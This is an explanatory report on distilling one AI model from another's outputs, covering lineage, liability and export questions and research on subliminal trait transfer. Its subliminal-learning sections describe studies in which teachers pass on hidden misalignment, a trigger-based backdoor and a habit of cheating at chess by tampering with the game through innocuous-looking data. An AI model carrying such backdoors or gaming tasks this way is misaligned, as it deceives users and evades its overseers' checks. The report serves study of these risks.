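# Who answers for an AI model trained on another model's outputs: lineage, responsibility and origin

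## How one model is trained on another's outputs, and what is in dispute

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. AI companies do this routinely, mostly with their own models. But the teacher and student can also come from rival developers in different countries, and then it is unclear whose safety promises cover the student, who pays if it does damage, and whose export rules apply to it. The answers depend partly on law and partly on how much of the teacher ends up in the student.

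### Training and weights

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Some developers publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open models, explains that anyone can then reuse or modify such an "open-weight" model. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell the model's answers.

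Training sets a model's weights. The developer runs text through the model and uses a formula called the loss function to measure how little probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and the process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training adapts to particular uses with much less computing power. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

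Distillation mostly happens in post-training, so the student usually starts from a base model that somebody has already paid for. The base model is the set of weights the student has before training on any of the teacher's outputs.

### From prompts to a trained student

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at mathematics. It first assembles a large set of problems, perhaps by writing a few and having a model invent variations. It sends them to the teacher model, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software query another company's model. The answers come back as text, and the developer discards many of them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual filters, which remove near-duplicates and incoherent passages, check the format, and score what is left with another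 model. In mathematics and programming, the developer can also check each answer mechanically and keep only the correct ones.

To train the student, the developer feeds it a prompt followed by the teacher's answer, and the algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make each successive token of that answer more probable. The prompt provides context but does not count towards the loss. The training set can be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art models.

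The finished dataset is partly the work of the student's developer, who chose the questions and decided which answers to keep. The result of training also depends on the student's capacity, and a stronger teacher does not reliably make a better student. Van Duijn and colleagues describe small students that gained more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long reasoning.

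### Two loss functions

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google. They observed that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could move to a model with a different structure. They preferred to think of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a second model can learn from examples.

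They also saw that the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a many times smaller chance of being a carrot, and the difference shows how the classifier generalises. So they trained small models to match all of a large model's probabilities. They first flattened the distribution by raising a setting called temperature, so that the small probabilities counted for more. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller, conventionally trained one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because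 it had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

For a language model, write $c_t$ for the prompt plus the answer up to position $t$, $V$ for the vocabulary, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the student's, where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. The loss for matching the full distribution is

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_t \sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid c_t)\,\log p_\theta(a \mid c_t).$$

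At any given position, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that minimising this loss also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

The other loss needs only text. If $y_t$ is the token that actually appeared at position $t$ of the teacher's answer, it is

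$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid c_t),$$

the ordinary next-word loss, applied to text that happens to come from a model.

For example, suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.07 and Melbourne 0.03, while the student gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The full loss at this position is about 0.76 (in natural logarithms), and lowering it moves all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A developer who has only text will most likely receive the one word "Canberra". The loss is then 0.69, and training makes Canberra more probable but doesn't teach the student that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne. If the developer asks many times, and the provider samples from the teacher's unaltered probabilities, Sydney and Melbourne will appear about 7% and 3% of the time, and the average loss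 on the sampled words will approach the full loss. Sampled text therefore does contain information about the teacher's distribution, but each answer contains only a little, and an outsider has to buy more answers to learn more.

Outsiders usually have only a proprietary model's text to train on, because the makers of models such as GPT-5 and Claude give customers the generated text but not the underlying scores (Chen, Wang and colleagues, *SODA*, 2026). However, OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) explained how to request the probabilities of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. A later thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support such requests. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps are also valuable training material.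 According to Anthropic's documentation, customers see at most a summary of Claude's reasoning.

Even a short list of the teacher's probabilities would be useful. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, Ghita and Desai (2026) kept only the likeliest 0.01% of tokens in the teacher's vocabulary. Students in the Qwen3 family showed no loss on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A second family of models needed 0.1%.

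Outsiders can improve on the plain text loss. A student that trains only on finished answers gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore paired each teacher answer with the student's own earlier attempt and trained the student to prefer the teacher's. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained another model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and used its output as feedback. Using only the teacher's text, their student, with 14 billion weights, became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, when a model graded their answers to a set of chat prompts, though this is a narrower result than equal ability.

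From here on, "distillation" means training on sampled text without access to the teacher's weights, unless stated otherwise.

### Copying, fine-tuning and in-house distillation

Distillation differs from copying a model's weights. Someone who copies the weights file has the whole model at once, without training it, and can modify it at will. Toner (2026), who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimates in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that this file runs to several terabytes for today's leading models. Toner also told the senators that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale and works only as part of a larger training process. According to *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), someone distilling from outside lacks the teacher's weights, token scores, internal states and training data.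 Distillation does not aim for exact reproduction, and the student has its own weights and often a different size and design.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model is closer to copying than training on another model's outputs is, because the developer starts from the original weights and changes them, often only a little. A developer can also do both, by downloading one company's open weights and then training them on answers from a second company's model. A model's lineage is the record of which weights went into it and which models' outputs it was trained on.

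Some companies distil their own large models into smaller ones. Google reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that the smaller models in the series learned from a teacher's next-token probabilities, and that it kept only a short list of these for each position to save storage. Google could use the first loss function because it owned the teacher. It also answers for both models, so nobody has to decide which of two developers is responsible.

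Lineage can quickly become unclear. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, an essay by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, describes a developer who uses a GPT model to make training data for a small tool that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer then trains a third model on the large amount of new data the tool produces. Lambert leaves open whether this third model is "distilled from GPT", and the answer depends on the reason for asking.

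### What the disputes are about

Hardly anyone objects to distillation itself; the objections concern access, consent and consequences. Toner points out that academics often distil from commercial models, and that most people in the field accept this so long as the result does not compete with the original. The legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) quotes the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models.

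In the cases that have reached the news, American companies accuse Chinese ones of using false accounts to collect answers on a huge scale. These accusations concern both how the Chinese companies got access and whether the providers consented to the use. Consent can be in dispute even when access is legitimate, because a customer with a genuine, paid account may still breach the provider's terms of service, which generally forbid using the outputs to build a competing model. According to Interconnects, providers have largely not enforced that term.

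The consequences are less settled. Anthropic says that student models trained on illicitly gathered outputs can acquire its models' capabilities without the safeguards against misuse. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but it may still be true. Sokhansanj lists whether distillation "transfers or strips away safeguards" among the questions a government institute should study before Congress legislates. Experiments could test this, and the answer bears on three legal questions that public debate tends to treat as one.

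One dispute is whether a developer's safety commitments and legal duties extend to a student that the developer has never seen. The developer may have promised to test its own model for dangerous abilities before release, to train it to refuse certain requests, or to report serious incidents, and in some places the law requires such things. The student might pick up a habit of refusing from the training data, but it can't take on a duty to run tests that way, so some person or company has to.

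Liability is about who has to pay. If a student model gives ruinous advice or helps a criminal, the injured person looks for someone to sue. The developers may also sue each other if one used the other's outputs without permission.

A government that uses export controls to limit who may receive an advanced model has to decide whether those controls also cover a foreign student model trained on that model's outputs. Officials may also need to decide which country the student model comes from. Customs law has long-standing tests for origin, but they apply to goods.

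Questions about fault and origin can have different answers for the same student model. A court might find the teacher model's developer blameless for harm the student caused, while an export office in the same country treats the student as controlled technology because of where the technology came from.

For each question, any of four parties could be held responsible. The teacher's developer knows the teacher best and can refuse to sell its answers, but may not know that the student exists. The student's developer chose the base model, the prompts and the filters, and can test the student before releasing it. A later modifier can change the model's behaviour again, sometimes at trivial cost. Whoever deploys the model sees how people use it and can switch it off, but may know nothing about its lineage. One company often fills two of these roles.

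### Model S, an invented example

Real developers seldom publish enough figures to apply a legal test to their models, so this report uses an invented student, Model S, with fixed figures. Firm A, in country A, owns the teacher. Firm B, in country B, pre-trains a base model from scratch, buys a million of the teacher's answers and trains the base model on them. Firm C, in country C, fine-tunes the result and sells it. "Operations" are the individual calculations performed during training.

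| Step | Firm | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training from scratch | B | 10^25 | $30m |
| A million teacher answers | A (sells to B) | none on Model S | $1.5m |
| Training on those answers | B | 10^23 | $0.5m |
| Tuning for sale | C | 10^22 | $0.2m |

Model S scores 40 on a benchmark before it trains on the teacher's answers and 70 afterwards. B also trains a control, a copy of the same base model, on the same number of answers that B produced itself. The control scores 55.

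The total cost is $32.2m. Pre-training accounts for 93% of that and for almost 99% of the operations, while the teacher's answers make up less than 5% of the cost. Anyone who measures by effort will call Model S firm B's product. The benchmark gives a different picture. Training on the teacher's answers added 30 points, and the control suggests that B could have had 15 of them without A. The other 15, half the gain, came from using the teacher's answers in place of home-made ones. (A single score says nothing about whether the teacher's refusals or quirks came along too.)

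In this version, B paid for the answers and A agreed to the sale. If B had instead gathered the same million answers through false accounts, the table would not include the $1.5m payment to A, but the same training would produce the same weights and scores.

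## Theory and experiments on traits passed through unrelated data

Since 2025, researchers have documented cases of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data that have no visible connection with the trait. A developer who buys a teacher's answers can read them before training and delete anything the student shouldn't learn, but this doesn't reliably keep such traits from being passed on. The visible contents of the dataset therefore don't fully determine what the student can inherit.

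### The original experiments

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a version in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In the main experiment, they instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to love owls, and then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining replies, leaving out the instruction about owls, and asked it fifty differently worded questions about its favourite animal. It answered "owl" 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% afterwards. Training on numbers from a model that had not been told to love owls had no such effect. The researchers got similar results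 with other animals and with trees, and found that traits could also pass through computer code and written-out reasoning.

A fondness for owls is harmless, so the researchers also tried a malicious teacher. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which earlier work had shown makes models hostile in unrelated conversations. This teacher also wrote number sequences, and the filter now removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of a set of neutral questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for control students. Hughes's news report on the study, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, takes its title from an answer given by a malicious teacher's student.

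The researchers then paired teachers and students built on different base models, and the effect mostly vanished. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which passed traits to each other. The researchers reported that these two models had started from the same initial weights.

### The theorem

A theorem in the study explains why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both begin with weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one training step that lowers some loss $L_T$, such as one that rewards naming owls, and arrives at $\theta_0+\delta$. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any inputs. According to the theorem, the student's step cannot point against $\delta$. Unless it is at right angles to $\delta$, a small enough step also lowers the student's own $L_T$, even though the student never trained on that loss.

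The argument is short if imitation means reducing half the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output on the training inputs responds to each weight at $\theta_0$. For a small $\delta$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

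A squared length cannot be negative, whatever the inputs. Since $\delta$ is the direction in which the teacher's training lowered $L_T$, any movement along it also lowers $L_T$ for the student. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gets the same sign by tracing the step through the layers that the outputs share.

The theorem covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result that applies near the starting point shared by teacher and student. As the teacher moves away from that point, its outputs first become more distinctive and so easier to learn from, but beyond some distance the student can recover less of the change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied many steps in a small image classifier and concluded that the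 gradient alignment lasts and passes the trait to the student.

The experimental setup came from the original study. A small network has ten outputs, one for each digit, and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to read handwritten digits. A student with the same initial weights trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. This student learns to classify more than half the test digits correctly, but a student with different initial weights does not.

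### A worked example

The theorem is easy to check on a model with two weights, $(w_1, w_2)$, whose answer to an input $(x_1, x_2)$ is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The teacher's weights start at (0,0), and it trains once on the input (1,1), where the desired answer is 2. With a step size of 0.5, its weights become (1,1), and it now answers 2, which is the trait.

The student is not trained on the input (1,1). It trains once, with the same step size, on the teacher's output for the input (1,0), which is 1. The table shows the results for three starting points, all of which give 0 for (1,1) before training.

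| Student's start | Its answer on (1,0); teacher's is 1 | Weights after the step | Its answer on the unseen (1,1); teacher's is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), shared with the teacher | 0 | (0.5,0) | from 0 to 0.5 |
| (3,−3) | 3 | (2,−3) | from 0 to −1 |
| (−3,3) | −3 | (−1,3) | from 0 to 2 |

The student moves towards the teacher's trait from the shared start. It moves away from the trait when it starts at (3,−3), even though it comes to imitate the teacher better on its training input. When it starts at (−3,3), it happens to land exactly on the teacher's answer. A different start therefore removes the guarantee of transfer but doesn't rule it out, and experiments are needed to show how often transfer still happens.

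Even with a shared start, the guarantee covers only the trait the teacher's step targeted. On another unseen input, (−1,2), the teacher outputs 1, but the shared-start student moves away from that value, from 0 to −0.5.

### What the numbers carry

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the mechanism in language models. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher model much like a steering vector, and that training a student model on number sequences the teacher writes under that instruction installs a similar vector in the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the sequences, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

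A vector that means "cats" in one model also changes which numbers that model chooses, because of accidental connections in its weights. A student with the same accidental connections can fit the changed numbers by adopting the vector, which also makes it like cats. An unrelated model has different connections. Blank and colleagues found that a model's own vectors helped it predict its own numbers that carried a trait, while the vectors of OLMo, an open model, made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hadley and Gultepe support this account in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). They added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, which should create more accidental connections, and transfer became substantially stronger.

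### The dispute over LoRA

Most experiments on open models have not retrained the whole student. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method that freezes the existing weights and learns a small correction to add to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can have. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

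Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on this shortcut. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences from a copy of itself that they had told to love cats. The untrained model mentioned cats in 9.5% of its answers about favourite animals. The trained student did so in 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.4% at rank 128, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. When they tested the rank-8 student without the system prompt (the standing text that precedes a conversation) it had trained with, the rate fell from 39.0% to 2.6%. They saw almost no effect at any rank in Llama, a third model family.

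Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a flaw in this comparison. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need a much larger one. With a suitable rate for each, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. On 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. On 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, so a company that retrains all of its student's weights may still pass on the teacher's traits. The extra sequences had to be new. High-rank students that went through the same 10,000 sequences forty times never caught up with students that saw 25,800 different ones twice.

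So the effect doesn't need LoRA, though LoRA makes it appear with far less data. The main percentages are closer to an upper limit than to what a developer should expect, because Feng and colleagues report each student at the learning rate that produced the most transfer. When they instead picked the rate at which the student best predicted unseen numbers from the teacher, as an ordinary developer might, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but those for owls and dogs hardly did.

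### Neighbouring traits and complex ones

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that an auditor who suspects inheritance would often miss the largest change in the student by asking only about the teacher's known trait. In each of 30 conditions, they gave 30 teachers one trait each, such as a favourite colour, city or animal. They usually trained each student on 10,000 outputs, then measured how much the probability of each of the 30 possible answers had changed. The conditions covered five models and several kinds of data, including numbers, chemical symbols and code.

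In 678 of the 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 of those, an answer from the same group, such as another shade of green, gained more. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". With a vermilion teacher, all four reds in the test rose together at first. By the end of training, "red" had gained 10.89 in log-probability over a control student, making it more than 50,000 times as likely. "Vermilion" had gained 0.16, an increase in probability of about 17%.

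The measure exaggerates changes in answers that were very unlikely to begin with, although Zhao and Zhong report that the pattern persists when they rank answers by final probability. The teacher's trait still came first in about a quarter of cases, compared with one in thirty by chance. The numbers seem to push the student towards a group of related ideas, and the student's existing preferences help determine where it ends up. The teacher and student shared a base model in all of these pairs.

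Preferences are also simple. Nature Asia, in its notice of the journal version, relays the original researchers' caveat that more complex traits needed further study. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, took this up with three kinds of trait:

- **A skill.** They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions and filtered out anything about letters or spelling. A student trained on those answers went from 27.3% to 44.1% on counting questions, and to 59.8% when the researchers restricted LoRA to one part of both models. A control student stayed at 26.6%.
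- **A backdoor,** meaning a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number sequences did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for male names.
- **Cheating.** The researchers steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task that a model can win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

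The chess result and the 23.5% figure relied on the teacher's next-token probabilities, which an outside distiller rarely gets. With sampled text alone, transferring the backdoor took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. Its rate peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. The letter-counting result used plain text, so it is more relevant to a company that buys answers.

### Students built on unrelated weights

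Companies that distil a rival's closed model usually start from a different base, so results across model families matter most for the disputes in this report. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, an NVIDIA model, on answers from the letter-counting Qwen teacher. It scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. Direct training on the task raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it could learn to count letters but did not learn this from the teacher's answers.

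Feng and colleagues used much more data, training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 tries before training. The effect on Llama is real but small, and they ran each setting only once.

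Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) present the largest challenge to the shared-weights rule in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small open models whose makers released versions that differ in controlled ways, and did thousands of training runs with different settings. For each kind of teacher-student pair, they counted how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

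| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row has far more successes than chance alone would produce, so transfer does not require a shared start. A shared start does make transfer much more common and usually much larger, though the largest gain between Pythia models that shared neither weights nor data order was 61 points. Most of these models had 160 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained for so long that its general language ability declined.

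When the student could learn from the teacher's probabilities, Tang and colleagues found that traits transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including larger ones. But those probabilities can include the animal's name, even where the text never mentions it. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost no transfer remained once they removed animal names from the calculation.

Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, perhaps because the prose still contains hints of the trait. In a method called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday instructions, and another model deletes every answer that seems to show the preference. Students from other families still pick it up. Feng and colleagues examined one such dataset, from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, and found words such as "grace" and "reverence"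 in about one row in two hundred. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a different model, students named Catholicism about half as often. Better filtering therefore helps with this kind of transfer, but a list of random-looking numbers contains much less for a filter to detect.

### Consequences for lineage

When teacher and student share base weights, a clean dataset is not evidence that the student inherited none of the teacher's traits. Statistical checks on the data would not reliably show whether it did either, because the signal takes different forms in different models. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences that kept only how often the teacher used each number. These sequences reproduced 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An inspector would have to test the student itself for the suspected trait and similar ones, and compare it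 with a control.

Training data are a better guide to what a student will learn when its starting weights are unrelated to the teacher's. This is the case for Model S, since firm B pre-trained its base from scratch. The closest experiment, which trained a Llama student on a million Qwen sequences, suggests that hidden traits from firm A's teacher would be faint or absent in Model S. It does not cover what the answers openly teach, such as how to solve a problem or when to refuse. If B had instead started from open weights that A had also used to build the teacher, the same million answers could have carried much more of the teacher's hidden traits, and B could not have found them by reading the answers.

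Someone therefore has to check that a lineage record names the right base weights. Tang and colleagues found that published Pythia variants labelled as having different initial weights actually had the same ones, so they had to train new variants before they could run the comparison.

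## Experiments on what ordinary distillation passes on: ability, refusals and censorship

A developer who buys a teacher model's answers wants the skills they openly show, such as solving an equation or repairing a program, not the hidden traits that pass on by accident. The public debate about distillation is mostly about this intended kind of learning. In experiments so far, skill has usually passed to the student, though often less of it than the raw scores suggest. Refusals have passed on much less reliably, and political censorship has hardly passed on at all unless the training data included censored answers.

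### Measuring the teacher's contribution

A student's score can rise during distillation for reasons that have little to do with the teacher. The student practises the format of the test, learns to finish before it runs out of tokens, and works through problems that its own developer chose. To isolate the teacher's contribution, take the student's result and subtract that of a control that had comparable training without the teacher's data:

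$$\text{contribution} = \text{score}(\text{base} + \text{teacher's data}) - \text{score}(\text{base} + \text{control's training}).$$

The control for Model S was trained on firm B's own answers. By that comparison, firm A's teacher contributed 15 of the 30 points gained. B had other options, and the last two rows of this table add invented scores for them.

| What the control copy does | Control's score | Teacher's contribution |
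|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40 | 30 |
| Trains on a million of B's own answers | 55 | 15 |
| Trains on a million answers from a free open-weight model | 66 | 4 |
| Learns by trial and error, for the same money | 72 | −2 |

The right control depends on how the number will be used. An engineer who wants to know how much better A's answers are than home-made ones would use the second row. A government considering cutting B off from A's teacher needs to know what B would do instead. If a free model is almost as good a teacher, B loses only 4 points under the ban.

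The negative number in the last row is realistic. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a program rewards successful attempts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares small Qwen models trained this way with copies trained on a teacher's reasoning. The copies did worse, even when the teacher had eight attempts at every question and the copies trained only on its correct solutions.

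The same subtraction works for refusals and political opinions. Many studies skip it and compare the student only with the same model before training, so they attribute every change during training to the teacher.

### Ability

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the trained models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. Closer tests showed that the models had picked up its fluent, confident style but had gained little on tasks that the training answers did not cover.

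Distillation looked much more powerful in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model, and six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 samples. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) relays DeepSeek's report that the smaller models did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini on mathematics and programming tests. A student model has more to learn from a written-out solution than from a bare answer, because the loss covers every intermediate step.

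Naseh and colleagues got a smaller version of this result by training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on only 1,000 worked examples. Its score rose from 77.0% to 84.6% on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 33.8% to 41.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It stayed at 16.7% on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics contest.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (late 2026) reports a much larger gain in chemistry. Two Qwen students trained on the same reasoning by Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. On questions about chemical reactions, the score of the student with 27 billion weights rose from 26.3% to 79.0%, well above Kimi K3's own score. The student with 8 billion weights never learned reactions that form rings containing an atom other than carbon, while the larger student reached 42.7% on them. Since both students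 had the same training data, the paper concludes that pre-training had limited what the smaller one could learn.

The student beat its teacher, but it also had the recorded products of the reactions to learn from, and the paper attributes only part of the lead to the teacher's reasoning. The 52.7-point gain also overstates how much chemistry the student learned. Before training, fewer than half of its attempts reached an answer within the token limit, and afterwards it answered within a few hundred tokens. A control model trained only to answer briefly would have achieved some of the same gain.

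Brevity also complicates the evidence on agent tasks, where a model works through many steps using tools. In *What does the DeepSeek-V4 distill actually add to a 9B Qwen?*, Hessling ran a hobbyist's distilled model and the official Qwen model it came from on the same computer. The distilled model finished all five agent tasks, while the official one hit an 8,000-token limit on its thinking in three of them. Five prompts are too few to establish much, and the test did not include a third model that had learned brevity from a different source for comparison.

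CTGT, a small AI company in San Francisco, included a better control in a study it released in July 2026. The study aimed to teach finance to a student model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Whenever the student got a problem wrong, the software found the first faulty step and inserted a short hint, and the student continued by itself. CTGT then trained the student on roughly the next 100 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the hints for one copy of the student, and another copy wrote its own.

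According to Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a vendor's analysis of the study, the two copies had similar finance scores. By the definition above, DeepSeek's contribution was therefore small. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, says the company chose to ship the self-taught version, which scored 83.61% on the FinanceReasoning test. That beat Kimi K3's 81.93% under an 8,000-token limit, but Kimi K3 reached 89.92% with 100,000 tokens.

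### Why the strongest teacher is often not the best

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports a systematic test of teacher-student pairs, in which neither size nor model family predicted the best pairing. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion weights often produced weaker students than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1 often failed to help a Qwen student with 3 billion weights, and a teacher with 4 billion could be ineffective for a student with 14 billion. Teachers from a distant model family often did worse, perhaps because their way of reasoning was unfamiliar to the student.

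*TraceForge* (2026) tests whether familiarity matters. Its method generates reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. In two comparisons that held the questions and answers fixed, students trained on this reasoning scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than students trained on the teacher's own. Students trained with the method also scored 21 and 35 points higher than students trained on reasoning and answers taken directly from Qwen-Max, the strongest teacher the developers could legally use.

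These results make it harder to say who deserves credit for a student's ability. In the comparison with fixed answers, the improvement came from the student's developer adapting the lesson. *TraceForge* also describes a variant for teams that don't want to train on answers from Claude or OpenAI's models. In this variant, a Qwen model writes the final answer, and the paper says the resulting data belong "on every count" to the student's own family. That is true of the tokens in the training set, but if the reasoning was built around a Claude answer, Claude still influenced the student. A lineage record that named only the last model to write the text would miss that influence.

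### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

American policy depends heavily on how much Chinese developers have gained from distilling American models, which these experiments can't settle. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the gain is large enough to justify government action. Lambert, the open-model researcher, thinks that distillation helps but that its importance is exaggerated.

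Both start from Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese firms collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, was fine-tuned on a set of 20 billion tokens, so he accepts that the Claude data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But developers still have to work out how to use the data, and researchers have often found that a new teacher model makes the student model worse.

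CNAS compares Lambert's token estimate with the fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. It says the Claude data would exceed that set "by orders of magnitude" even if split three ways, but an equal split gives each firm only 8 to 21 times as much. The real split was very uneven. DeepSeek's share was about 150,000 exchanges, or 1.5 to 4 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set. Nearly all the rest went to the other two firms.

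CNAS also argues that the firms are technically skilled and compete in a harsh market, so they would be unlikely to keep paying for data that didn't help. It adds that some Chinese researchers have spoken of their industry's reliance on shortcuts, and that China has fewer companies selling expert-written training data, which might mean that its developers get such data from American models. These points are reasonable evidence that distillation is useful to the firms, but much weaker evidence of how large the benefit is, since a firm will buy any data worth more than its price.

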